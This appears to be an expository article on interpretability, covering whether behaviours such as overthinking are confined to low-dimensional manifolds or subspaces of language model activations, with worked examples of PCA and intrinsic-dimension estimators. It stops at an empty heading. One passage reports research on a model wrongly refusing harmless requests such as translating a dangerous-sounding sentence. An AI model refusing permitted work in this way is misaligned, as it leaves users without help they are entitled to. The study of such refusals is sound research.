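# Low-dimensional manifolds in language model activations, and whether behaviours such as overthinking are confined to them

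## What activations, subspaces and manifolds are, and what "confined" can mean

*Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that overthinking, meaning needlessly long reasoning, lies on a low-dimensional manifold in a model's activations. Pushing the activations along a direction within that manifold shortened the output of several models by up to 71%, with little or no loss of accuracy in most cases.

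The claim that a behaviour such as overthinking lies on a low-dimensional manifold comes from interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks do from the numbers inside them. A low-dimensional manifold is, roughly, a thin sheet or curve in a much larger space. If a behaviour occupied such a small region, engineers could detect it there and reduce it without changing much else. Whether it does depends on what "lies on" means, because people use the phrase for claims of very different strength.

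### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the computation.

Nearly all such models are transformers, which process the sequence in a stack of layers. For every token the model holds a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, a picture that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). One layer's work comes down to a sum:

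h(after) = h(before) + a + m

Here a comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m comes from a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. An activation is the vector h for one token at one layer. Its number of coordinates, called the ambient dimension, is 768 in GPT-2 Small and several thousand in models with billions of parameters.

A model with 28 layers produces 280,000 activations over 10,000 tokens of reasoning, one per layer for each token. Because attention carries context forward, the activation at the last token can hold information about the whole text so far, and many experiments keep only that one.

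### Concepts as directions

The search for structure in activations usually starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and that an activation extends further along that direction when the concept is more strongly present. An early sign came from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", so roughly the same direction separates the male and female words in both pairs. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the term's current popularity to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). The survey distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every concept a model uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which only some are.

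Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, write the strong version as a sum:

h = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + aₖcₖ

Each c is the direction of one concept, and each a is a positive amount of that concept. Only a few concepts appear in any one sum. For example, the activation for "Paris" might combine France, capital cities and art, but probably not baseball.

If concepts are directions, editing an activation along one of them, which is called steering, should change what the model does. In the simplest form of steering, the experimenter replaces the activation h with h + αv while the model runs, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. A common choice for v is the difference-in-means direction, which is the average activation with a behaviour minus the average without it. To suppress a behaviour, the experimenter can instead remove the component of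 h along v.

A space with d coordinates can hold only d exactly perpendicular directions, and a model seems to need far more concepts than that. Many more directions fit if they only have to be nearly perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, some 28,000 directions chosen at random will probably all lie within about 6 degrees of a right angle to one another. With a tolerance of about 12 degrees, the number exceeds 10¹⁷. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, a measurement of one concept also includes a little of every other concept present. This interference stays small as long as few concepts are present at once. Elhage and colleagues call this kind of storage superposition. Directions may not even have to be nearly perpendicular. The post *Alternative Models of Superposition* describes a toy model that represents dozens of features in two dimensions, because its training score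 measures only how well it reconstructs the features that are active.

The strong version of the hypothesis does not always hold. Lee and colleagues list several exceptions, including days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Whether a concept looks linear also depends on how the experimenter defines it. Researchers studying a model of the board game Othello used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept along a direction. Probes trained to tell white stones from black reached only 62–75% accuracy, but those trained to tell "my stone" from "your stone" reached 99%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

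### Subspaces, manifolds and two kinds of dimension

Several directions span a subspace, which is the flat set of all points you can reach from the origin by moving along them. Each subspace has a projection P, a matrix that keeps the part of a vector inside the subspace and drops the rest. A vector h is then the sum of Ph, the part inside the subspace, and (I − P)h, the part outside, where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged.

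A manifold is a smooth set that looks flat close up but may bend, as the surface of the Earth does. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. Its linear dimension is the number of straight directions needed to span it. For real, noisy data, this is the number needed to capture most of the variance.

A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because a single angle locates any point on it. Its linear dimension is 2, because it fits in a plane but not on a straight line.

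A curve can spread across any number of dimensions, even though one number locates each point on it. An example is the curve whose point at angle t has the coordinates cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t and so on, up to cos 50t and sin 50t. It spreads equally through all 100 coordinates. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, would need 70 directions to account for 70% of its variance, so PCA alone would not reveal that the set is a curve.

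Something similar happens in practice. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted curves with a single intrinsic coordinate to a model's activations for people's ages and for letters of the alphabet. They did the fitting inside a 64-dimensional subspace from PCA. (The 64 was a setting they chose, not a measurement of how many dimensions the curves need.)

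The gap can also arise without bending. If every activation is a sum of a few concept directions, as in the formula above, then the activations form many flat pieces, one for each combination of concepts that occurs. Mackey and colleagues compare a simple case to honeycomb. Each piece has as many dimensions as it has concepts, but the pieces point in different directions and together can span the whole space. Activations can therefore have low intrinsic dimension without lying in a small subspace, even where the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly.

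A set with edges where pieces meet is not strictly a smooth manifold, but the literature uses the word loosely. In Huang and colleagues' work on overthinking, the "manifold" is in practice a flat subspace they found with PCA.

### What counts as overthinking

Overthinking is reasoning that continues without improving the answer, such as repeated checking of a correct result. It affects reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace before the final answer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists it alongside hallucination among the typical failures of such models. To look for overthinking in activations, a researcher needs examples with and without it, and these are hard to label correctly.

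Length is the easiest label for overthinking, often combined with hesitation words such as "wait". Huang and colleagues compared two sets of questions. In the first, all five of a model's responses ran past 16,000 tokens, with more than 20 hesitation words. In the second, all five stayed under 1,000 tokens and had none. But hard problems also draw long, hesitant reasoning, some of it useful. *Know When to Stop* (2026) compared 960 traces that one model wrote on competition mathematics problems. Within each band of length, the traces that ended in a wrong answer contained more repeated calculation and more self-contradiction than those that ended in a right one.

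A stricter label depends on when the model could first have answered correctly. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) cut each trace at every line break and made the model answer immediately. Everything after the first cut that produced a correct answer counted as overthinking, which was labelled "verbose" if the final answer was still right and "harmful" if it was wrong. On questions that combine text and images, stopping at that cut would have raised accuracy by nearly 10% on average.

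That figure is probably somewhat too high, because a model that wavers between answers gets a new chance to be right at every cut. But luck does not seem to be the main explanation, because lucky guesses should be most common on multiple-choice questions, and harmful overthinking was rarer there (11%) than on questions with free answers (24%). In the same experiments, common early-stopping methods reduced verbose overthinking by up to half but did not fix the harmful kind. A subspace that controls one kind may therefore be largely unrelated to the other.

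Other groups measure the same idea differently. *DyCon* (2026) uses a second language model to find the step at which the correct answer first appears, then calculates the share of steps that come after it. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) samples answers repeatedly at each cut, so that a single lucky answer counts for less, and reports surplus length and lost accuracy separately.

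These labels can give opposite results for the same trace. By the first-correct-answer test, a 20,000-token trace that first reaches the right answer in its last line contains no overthinking, even though it is long and may be full of "wait". A 300-token trace that solves 2 + 3 in its first line and then checks it is nearly all overthinking by the same test, but a length threshold would miss it. As with the Othello stones, the choice of label may determine what geometry a researcher finds.

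### Four meanings of "confined"

Suppose a researcher has found a subspace of low dimension, with projection P. Let h be an activation from a run without the behaviour and g one from a run with it. Write B(h) for the amount of the behaviour that follows when the model continues from h. To say that the behaviour is confined to the subspace can then mean any of these:

- **(a) All activations lie near a small set.** In the flat case, h − μ ≈ P(h − μ) for every activation, with or without the behaviour, where μ is the overall average. In the curved case the activations lie near a manifold of low intrinsic dimension, and there may be no small subspace that holds it.
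- **(b) The average difference lies in the subspace.** If r is the average of g minus the average of h, then r ≈ Pr.
- **(c) The subspace is sufficient.** Changing only the part of the activation inside it produces the full change in behaviour: B(h + P(g − h)) ≈ B(g).
- **(d) The subspace is exclusive.** Changes outside it leave the behaviour as it was: B(h + (I − P)u) ≈ B(h) for any change u of ordinary size. (A large enough push in almost any direction will disrupt a model.)

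The first two describe where activations lie, and only (c) and (d) concern what the model does. The number of dimensions can also differ. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied how models represent whether an answer is correct. At the most informative layer, the activations had an intrinsic dimension of 8 to 12. Correct and incorrect answers separated best in a subspace of 2 to 8 dimensions, and in the five models tested for causal effects, at most five dimensions accounted for the effect.

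Reading (b) is weaker than it looks. Any single vector lies in a one-dimensional subspace, the line through it, so (b) is informative only if P is found without using r. Reading (b) also follows from the flat version of (a), with the same P, because the difference between two averages of points in a flat set is parallel to that set. This applies to rhyming or writing in French as much as to overthinking.

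An invented example shows how (a) and (b) can hold while (c) fails. In it, activations have three coordinates, (s, t, z), and z is always 0. The coordinate s is 1 if the text sounds hesitant and 0 if it does not. The coordinate t is 0 if two attempts at a sum agree, +1 if the first attempt is higher, and −1 if it is lower. The model writes 10t² extra checks. Concise runs are at (0, 0, 0), while overthinking runs are at (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) equally often.

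All the activations lie in a plane, so (a) holds. The two averages are (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0), so r lies along the first axis, and (b) holds for that axis. But setting s to 1 in a concise run produces no extra checks, so (c) fails. Setting t to 1 produces ten, so (d) also fails. The true cause, t, doesn't show up in the average because its positive and negative values cancel. This could not happen if B were a linear function of the activation, since (b) would then guarantee (c) on average. Transformer layers are not linear, so only an intervention can show whether (c) holds.

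The same thing happens in real models. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) examined how models keep what is true in reality separate from what is true in, for example, a picture. Edits along the difference-in-means direction switched one model's answer in 58.3% of cases, the same rate as edits along a random direction. Edits in a two-dimensional subspace trained for this purpose switched it in 96.7% of cases, and edits in a four-dimensional one in 100%. *COMPASS* (2026), which studied steering mathematical reasoning, likewise found that correct and incorrect answers could be read from a part of the model, but that this did not make the part useful for steering.

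*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example of a small network where only (d) fails. The network turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second coordinate plus the third, which equals x. Every activation lies on the line through the origin and (1, 0, 1), so if the output is the behaviour, (a), (b) and (c) all hold for that line. But adding ½ to the second coordinate, a change perpendicular to the line, raises the output by 1. Ordinary inputs never change that coordinate, but the output still depends on it. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction dormant.

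In the same network, an edit can succeed without revealing how the model normally works. When x = 0, the activation is (0, 0, 0). If we replace its component along the diagonal between the first two axes with the component from the x = 1 run, the activation becomes (½, ½, 0) and the output becomes 1, as it would for x = 1. But the first coordinate doesn't affect the output, and the second is always 0 in ordinary use. The edit worked by moving the activation to an off-manifold point, which the network's own activations never occupy.

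Researchers often also test necessity by removing the part of the activation inside the subspace, leaving (I − P)h, and checking whether the behaviour disappears. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) pairs this test with adding a direction, which tests sufficiency. Passing both tests does not establish (d). In the tiny network, the third coordinate passes both, because setting it can give the output any chosen value and deleting it makes the output zero, yet the second coordinate can also change the output. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) reports this problem in practice. It describes steering models towards truthful text along one axis of a two-dimensional subspace, but concludes from another group's results with a different subspace that its own is "neither a unique nor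 a complete causal mechanism for hallucination".

An engineer who only wants shorter reasoning can use a sufficient subspace, provided that editing it does no damage elsewhere. But the subspace must be exclusive if the engineer wants to monitor it and infer from a low reading that the model is not overthinking.

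## Collecting activations and counting their linear dimensions

Reading (a), that all activations lie near a small set, is the easiest of the four to test because it requires no intervention on the model. Researchers only need to collect activations and count their dimensions. But the count depends heavily on which activations they collect and how they count. Published figures for two models of the same size and shape differ by a factor of more than sixty.

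### Choosing a model and a layer

In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) tested models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and found that the number of PCA directions needed to account for 99% of the variance grows in proportion to the model's width. A count of 1,000 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing that width.

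The directions found in one model do not carry over to another, even one with the same design. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained several small transformers that differed only in their random seed. After aligning two of them by the directions they use to predict the next token, Oskin found that their concept subspaces were about 90° apart, as unrelated subspaces would be. A researcher who finds a subspace for overthinking in one model therefore has to search for it again in the next.

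The choice of layer matters because activation vectors get longer with depth. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, found this in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, using 10,000 prompts from Wikipedia text. If a researcher pools layers, the late ones dominate, because a vector ten times as long contributes a hundred times as much variance. Measuring each layer separately avoids this problem, since multiplying every activation by the same number changes none of the measures described below. *Intention Collapse* (2026), which studies a model's state just before it answers, measures layers separately. The last layer needs extra care because a normalisation step, applied only there, drastically alters the vectors. Schulte and Rügamer leave it out of most of their plots for this reason.

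Even within one layer, the effective number of dimensions depends on where activations are recorded. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports measurements before attention, after attention and after the small network that follows it. At the layer the paper calls the bottleneck, attention raised the effective number of dimensions by about 5% on average, and the small network lowered it by about 7%. These changes are small, but someone comparing two experiments that recorded at different points could mistake them for a finding.

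### Choosing tokens

An activation carries a lot of information about the token it belongs to. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) recorded Qwen3-8B's activations for nouns in many contexts. In the early and middle layers, almost all the nearest neighbours of a noun's activation came from the same noun in other sentences. So if "wait" appears much more often in one set of activations than in another, that word alone will separate the two sets. Recording at the same kind of token in both sets, such as the line break after each step, removes most of this difference.

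The dimension count also depends on a token's position in the text. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, the variance of the last token's activations is spread over more directions when the input is longer. The contrast sets used for overthinking compare long traces with short ones, so the difference in length could affect the count.

The worst problems come from the first token. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a very few coordinates take values up to 100,000 times larger than the others. In that paper, "activation" means a single coordinate, not the whole vector. In LLaMA2-7B these values appear in only two coordinates, and only at the starting token and the first full stop or newline. They stay much the same whatever the input. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in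 LLMs* (2025) repeats the definition that a model has massive activations if its largest coordinate exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median size.

Massive activations seem to work as fixed biases that draw attention towards the tokens where they occur. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced their appearance to one input coordinate of one layer's feed-forward network. When that coordinate's value passes a certain level, the network's output becomes massive. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that earlier accounts explained why a large value is useful, but not what sets its size or why it appears in one coordinate rather than another.

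Their effect on a dimension count is easier to explain. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a lower bound on how much one long vector can dominate. Let M be the squared length of the first token's activation and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Then one direction holds at least this share of the total:

M / (M + R)

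This is because the direction of the first vector already captures all of M, and the best direction captures at least as much of the total. Suppose a text has 1,001 tokens, and the first vector is 100 times as long as each of the others. Then M is 10,000, R is 1,000, and one direction holds at least 10/11 of the total, or about 91%. The other thousand activations could point in a thousand different directions, and the text would still look almost one-dimensional. Subtracting the average hardly helps, because one token in a thousand barely moves the average.

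Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues then checked this in six real models. The first token's vector became enormous in the same layers where the spread of the activations collapsed. In LLaMA3 8B, they removed what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to that token. Entropy, a measure of spread that is close to zero when the activations lie along a single direction, then stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

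They interpret the collapse as a stage of computation in which the middle layers compress information. That may be right, but the results differ when the first token is absent. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, recorded only the last token of each sentence in Llama 3 and found that the dimension rises towards the middle layers and then falls. Schulte and Rügamer, who also used last tokens, saw entropy rise steeply in the early layers and fall in later ones. The choice of tokens probably explains much of the disagreement.

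For most purposes, the remedy is to leave out the starting token and check for other outliers. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) discard any activation whose length is more than five standard deviations from the mean.

### Choosing prompts and a sample size

The same layer can give very different counts on different text. In a middle layer of Qwen3-8B, Wang, Ge and colleagues measured an effective dimension of 2,000 on computer code and 3,140 on Chinese text.

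Vocabulary can even reverse a comparison of dimensions. When Osman and colleagues compared nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B, nouns had the higher intrinsic dimension in nearly every layer, but the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When they used 25 words from each class and 400 examples of each word, prepositions had the higher dimension. They measured intrinsic rather than linear dimension, but the same caution applies to linear dimension. Two sets of prompts for a behaviour should match in vocabulary, topic and length as far as possible, or the count may reflect differences in these rather than in the behaviour.

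The number of samples limits how many dimensions an analysis can find. Two points lie on a line and three lie in a plane, so N activations, once centred on their average, span at most N − 1 dimensions. With 200 activations of 4,096 coordinates each, a variance-based method can find at most 199 dimensions. *Intention Collapse* addresses this by repeating the calculation on 25, 50, 100, 150 and 200 examples. If the estimate is still rising at 200, it depends on the number of examples as well as on the model.

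Tokens from the same document are also highly correlated, so a large number of tokens can contain few independent examples. For example, 40 reasoning traces of 5,000 tokens each supply 200,000 activations, but the averages of the 40 traces differ from one another in at most 39 independent directions. A general survey of a layer can avoid the problem by using many more tokens. Wang, Ge and colleagues used 10 million, and five repeats on fresh tokens gave an effective dimension of 2,523 for one attention output, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Studies of a particular behaviour rarely have that much data.

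### PCA step by step

With the activations in hand, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Stack the N activations as the rows of a matrix X, with one column for each coordinate.
2. Subtract the average activation from every row.
3. Compute the covariance matrix C = XᵀX / (N − 1). Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and its other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together.
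4. Find the eigenvectors of C, which are the directions v for which Cv = λv. The number λ, called the eigenvalue, is the variance of the data along v.
5. Sort the directions by eigenvalue, largest first.

Skipping step 2 can ruin the result, because the first direction will then mostly point from the origin to the average activation, which does not show how the activations differ.

The list of eigenvalues is called the spectrum, and there are several ways to turn it into a single number. The oldest is the variance ratio, which is the share of the variance that the first k directions hold:

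(λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (sum of all λ)

A researcher picks a threshold, such as 90%, and reports the smallest k that reaches it. Another measure is the participation ratio:

(sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is exactly D. If the eigenvalues are unequal, it is a kind of soft count in which large ones weigh more. The third measure uses entropy. Divide each eigenvalue by the total to get a share p, and compute

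H = −(sum of p ln p)

The effective rank is e raised to the power H, and it also equals D when D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero.

Suppose the eigenvalues are 6, 3 and 1. The first direction holds 60% of the variance and the first two hold 90%. The participation ratio is 100/46, or about 2.2, and the effective rank is about 2.5. Some researchers, including Wang, Ge and colleagues, compute the entropy from the square roots of the eigenvalues, which correspond to standard deviations. This makes the shares more equal and raises the effective rank to about 2.8.

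With three eigenvalues the measures nearly agree, but with thousands they can differ widely. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) notes that the participation ratio responds mainly to a few dominant peaks, and entropy to the long tail of small eigenvalues. Reporting only one of them therefore leaves out information about part of the spectrum.

The threshold is also a choice. Studies of language models have used 80%, 95% and 99%, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer any of them. In many spectra the eigenvalues decline gradually, with no gap to mark where the real dimensions end. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that thresholds of 80%, 90% and 95% gave different counts but similar trends between tokens. So changing the threshold usually changes how many dimensions a set is said to have, but it may not change which of two sets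 needs more directions.

Directions that explain little of the variance can still matter to the model. Wang, Ge and colleagues tested this in layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B by keeping only the leading directions and measuring how well the model still predicted text. Deleting the residual stream's activations makes prediction worse, and they had to keep 96.9% of the dimensions to recover 99% of that loss. For attention outputs, keeping 39.1% was enough to reach the same 99% recovery.

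### When two groups look like one small subspace

Pooling two groups of activations can make the data look low-dimensional even when neither group is. Suppose a researcher collects equal numbers of activations with and without a behaviour. Each group has a variance of 0.1 in each of 1,000 directions, and the two means are 10 apart.

Within each group all 1,000 eigenvalues are 0.1, so the participation ratio is 1,000. In the pooled data, each group's average lies 5 from the overall average. This adds 5² = 25 to the variance along the line that joins them. That direction now has an eigenvalue of 25.1, and the other 999 are unchanged. The total variance is 125, of which the first direction holds 25.1/125, or about 20%. The participation ratio becomes

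125² / (25.1² + 999 × 0.1²) = 15,625 / 640 ≈ 24

The other measures change much less:

| Measure | Within each group | Both groups pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 1,000 | 24 |
| Effective rank, from variances | 1,000 | 412 |
| Effective rank, from standard deviations | 1,000 | 972 |
| Directions for 70% of variance | 700 | 625 |
| Directions for 90% of variance | 900 | 875 |

Saying that these activations have "about 24 dimensions" would be arithmetically correct but quite misleading. The first 24 directions hold only 22% of the variance, and pooling added only one difference between two averages, which always lies on a line, as section 1 explained.

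Measuring within groups as well as across them catches this. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which examines how varied language models' answers are, reports the participation ratio within each group (averaged over the groups), for the group averages alone, and for all the data pooled. No simple formula relates the three figures, so none can be calculated from the other two.

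*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) describes a case similar to the invented example. It examines harmless requests that LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct wrongly refuses, such as a request to translate a sentence that sounds dangerous. Activations in the middle layers clustered mainly by task. Within a single task, the wrongly refused requests lay close to the ones the model answered. Pooling the tasks made refused and answered requests seem much further apart, because it mixed differences between tasks with differences in refusal.

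### Small samples and the participation ratio

Small samples make the two-group problem harder to see. Chun and colleagues showed that the usual estimate of the participation ratio is too low, by an amount that follows a simple approximate rule:

1/estimate ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true value

Here P is the number of samples and Q is the number of coordinates recorded, if these are a sample from a larger population. A researcher can record every coordinate in a language model, so the Q term drops out. For a group with a true participation ratio of 1,000, the rule gives a measured ratio of about 167 from 200 samples, 500 from 1,000 samples and 909 from 10,000.

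With only 100 samples per group, the invented example would therefore give a participation ratio of about 91 within each group and about 22 in the pool. The true values are 1,000 and 24, so most of the difference would be lost and both figures would look low.

The bias arises because the formula averages over pairs of samples, including pairs that match a sample with itself. Chun and colleagues correct it by leaving out the terms in which the same sample appears twice. They tested the correction on Llama 3 with 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With only a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate was much too low, while the corrected one stayed close to its value on the full set.

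### Comparing with data that has no structure

A dimension count should be compared with a baseline, the simplest being random data of the same size. By the rule above, 200 samples of pure noise in 4,096 dimensions have a participation ratio of about 190, so an observed value of 150 would be weak evidence of any structure.

Shuffling keeps more features of the real data and is therefore a stricter test. Shuffling each coordinate separately across all samples preserves its variance but destroys its relation to the others. If the count stays low after this, a few large coordinates are probably responsible, as with massive activations. The researcher can also shuffle within each group, which preserves the group averages but destroys the other correlations. In the two-group example, the pooled participation ratio would stay at 24, which shows that the gap between the averages fully explains that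 value.

Sequences need a different comparison, because a random walk looks low-dimensional under PCA. In a random walk each point is the previous point plus a random step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that for a long walk in a space with far more dimensions than steps, the share of variance in the k-th direction is

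6 / (π²k²)

The first direction then accounts for 61% of the variance, the first two for 76% and the first twelve for 95%. The participation ratio is exactly 2.5, even though the walk's steps are equally likely in every direction. The walk also traces a smooth curve when plotted along its first two directions, which a researcher could mistake for a manifold.

The activations along a reasoning trace may drift in a similar way, since each step builds on the one before. The strength of the effect depends on how far they drift. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied walks that are pulled back towards the centre. If the pull is strong enough, the points behave like independent samples.

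One remedy is to find the directions using half of the data and measure the variance along them in the other half. *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* (2017), a study of influenza evolution, reports that the bias towards the first direction largely disappears when the directions are computed from the first half of the walk and the variance from the second. For reasoning traces, it would be sensible to put different traces in each half, because neighbouring tokens in the same trace are too alike.

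PCA finds a small subspace when one exists. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes small transformers trained on sequences from a simple random process. In most of the settings tested, three directions held more than 90% of the variance in the residual stream.

### What spectra of language models look like

Larger models trained on ordinary text are very different. The first six rows below come from Wang, Ge and colleagues, who used 10 million tokens for each and computed effective rank from standard deviations. The last two come from Oskin and are typical values across five trained copies of the same model.

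| Model and layer | Text | Measure | Result | Ambient dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | Mixed English | Effective rank | 3,611 | 4,096 |
| Pythia-2.8B, middle | Mixed English | Effective rank | 2,327 | 2,560 |
| Qwen3-4B, middle | Mixed English | Effective rank | 990 | 2,560 |
| Qwen3-8B, middle | Code | Effective rank | 2,000 | 4,096 |
| Qwen3-8B, middle | Chinese | Effective rank | 3,140 | 4,096 |
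| GPT-2 Small, middle | Mixed English | Effective rank | 656 | 768 |
| 12-layer model, middle | Web text | Participation ratio | About 10 | 768 |
| 12-layer model, last | Web text | Participation ratio | 70 or more | 768 |

Wang, Ge and colleagues summarise the residual stream's effective rank as around 90% of the ambient dimension. That fits the Llama and Pythia models, but Qwen3-4B reaches only 39%, compared with 91% for a Pythia model of the same width.

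GPT-2 Small and Oskin's model have the same number of layers and coordinates, yet one has a measured dimension of 656 and the other about 10. The models were trained separately, and the treatment of outliers may differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the use of different measures. The participation ratio can be very small when a few directions are strong, even if hundreds of weaker ones are still in use.

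A low participation ratio is also not a reliable guide to what a model can do. Oskin trained a version of the model with every layer's content constrained to stay close to the directions used for prediction. The participation ratio in the earlier layers fell from about 25 to 14, but the model's scores on three standard language modelling tests stayed in the normal range.

These results are evidence against the flat version of reading (a) for activations in general, because a small subspace can hold much of the variance but leaves out directions the model uses. Activations from a single behaviour could still have a lower linear dimension, because they come from a narrower range of text. So the fairest comparison for overthinking is with activations from equally narrow text without overthinking, such as concise solutions to the same kind of problem.

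The evidence better supports the curved version of (a). Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues estimated that activations from the last token of 10,000 sequences had a linear dimension on the order of 1,000 and an intrinsic dimension on the order of 10. The intrinsic dimension, unlike the linear one, barely changed with the width of the model. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports intrinsic dimensions of 5 to 38 in models whose activations have 768 to 4,096 coordinates. If these estimates are right, about ten numbers could locate an activation on a curved or branching set that spans about a thousand directions.

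## Estimating intrinsic dimension from nearest neighbours

The estimate of about ten for the intrinsic dimension of a model's activations comes from the distances between neighbouring activations, not from straight directions. The calculation is simple enough to do by hand, but researchers disagree about whether it measures intrinsic dimension in a language model.

### Why near neighbours reveal dimension

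If points are spread evenly along a line, doubling the search radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours found. On a flat sheet the number grows fourfold, in a solid eightfold, and in a d-dimensional set by a factor of 2ᵈ, so the growth rate gives d. This holds however many coordinates the surrounding space has, and even if the set is curved, as long as it is approximately flat over the distances searched.

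Two neighbours are enough to use this idea. Let r₁ be the distance from an activation to its nearest neighbour, r₂ the distance to the second nearest, and μ the ratio r₂/r₁. If points are evenly spread nearby, the nearest one is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂. The part of that ball within r₂/x of the centre holds a share x⁻ᵈ of its volume, so

P(μ > x) = x⁻ᵈ

As the dimension increases, the distances from a point to its two nearest neighbours become more nearly equal. The median ratio of the second distance to the first is 2 on a line, about 1.07 in ten dimensions and about 1.007 in a hundred.

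### TwoNN, maximum likelihood and Gride

TwoNN, short for "two nearest neighbours", applies this rule directly. The rule implies that the average of ln μ is 1/d, so the estimate for N activations is

d = N / (ln μ₁ + ln μ₂ + … + ln μ_N)

Suppose five activations have ratios of 1.05, 1.10, 1.02, 1.20 and 1.08. Their logarithms are 0.049, 0.095, 0.020, 0.182 and 0.077, which add up to about 0.423. The estimated dimension is 5/0.423, or about 12.

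Five activations are far too few for a reliable estimate. The ratio of 1.20 makes up 43% of the sum, and without it the estimate would be about 17. With N independent ratios, the standard error is roughly the estimate divided by √N, which is 45% of the estimate for five activations and 1% for 10,000. Activations from the same text are not independent, so the real error is larger.

The maximum-likelihood estimator, which Levina and Bickel introduced in 2004, uses more neighbours. If Tⱼ is the distance from one activation to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at that activation from k neighbours is

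d = (k − 1) / [ln(Tₖ/T₁) + ln(Tₖ/T₂) + … + ln(Tₖ/Tₖ₋₁)]

With four neighbours at distances 1.00, 1.05, 1.08 and 1.10, this gives 3/0.160, or about 19.

A researcher then combines the estimates from all the activations, either by averaging their inverses and inverting the result, which for k = 2 is exactly TwoNN, or by averaging the estimates themselves. In the five-activation example, the separate estimates are about 20, 10, 50, 5 and 13. The first method gives 12 and the second gives 20. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* lists both methods as standard, so two papers that name the same estimator can report different dimensions just because they averaged differently.

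Gride, the generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator, compares more distant neighbours. Here μ is the distance to the n₂-th neighbour divided by the distance to the n₁-th, and n₂ is usually twice n₁. The probability density of μ is

f(μ) = d (μᵈ − 1)^(n₂ − n₁ − 1) / [μ^((n₂ − 1)d + 1) · B(n₂ − n₁, n₁)]

where B is the beta function, which makes the total probability 1. The estimate is the value of d that makes the observed ratios most probable. With n₁ = 1 and n₂ = 2 this is TwoNN again. For large n₁ there is a shortcut: the larger ball holds twice as many points as the smaller one, so μᵈ is about 2, and d is about ln 2 / ln μ. If the 64th neighbour is 1.05 times as far away as the 32nd, d is about 14.

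The main reason to use more distant neighbours is noise, which shifts each point a little in every direction. Over distances shorter than these shifts, even points from a thin sheet are spread in every direction, so the estimate climbs towards the ambient dimension. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) tested this on 24 artificial manifolds, with noise equal to 40% of the typical gap between neighbours. Its method compares distances and angles in the data with those in simulated data of each possible dimension. The average error fell from 27.7% to 17.6% when the method used Gride's ratios instead of ratios based on the nearest neighbour. The drawback is that a larger neighbourhood is less likely to be flat and evenly filled.

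### How the choice of neighbours changes the question

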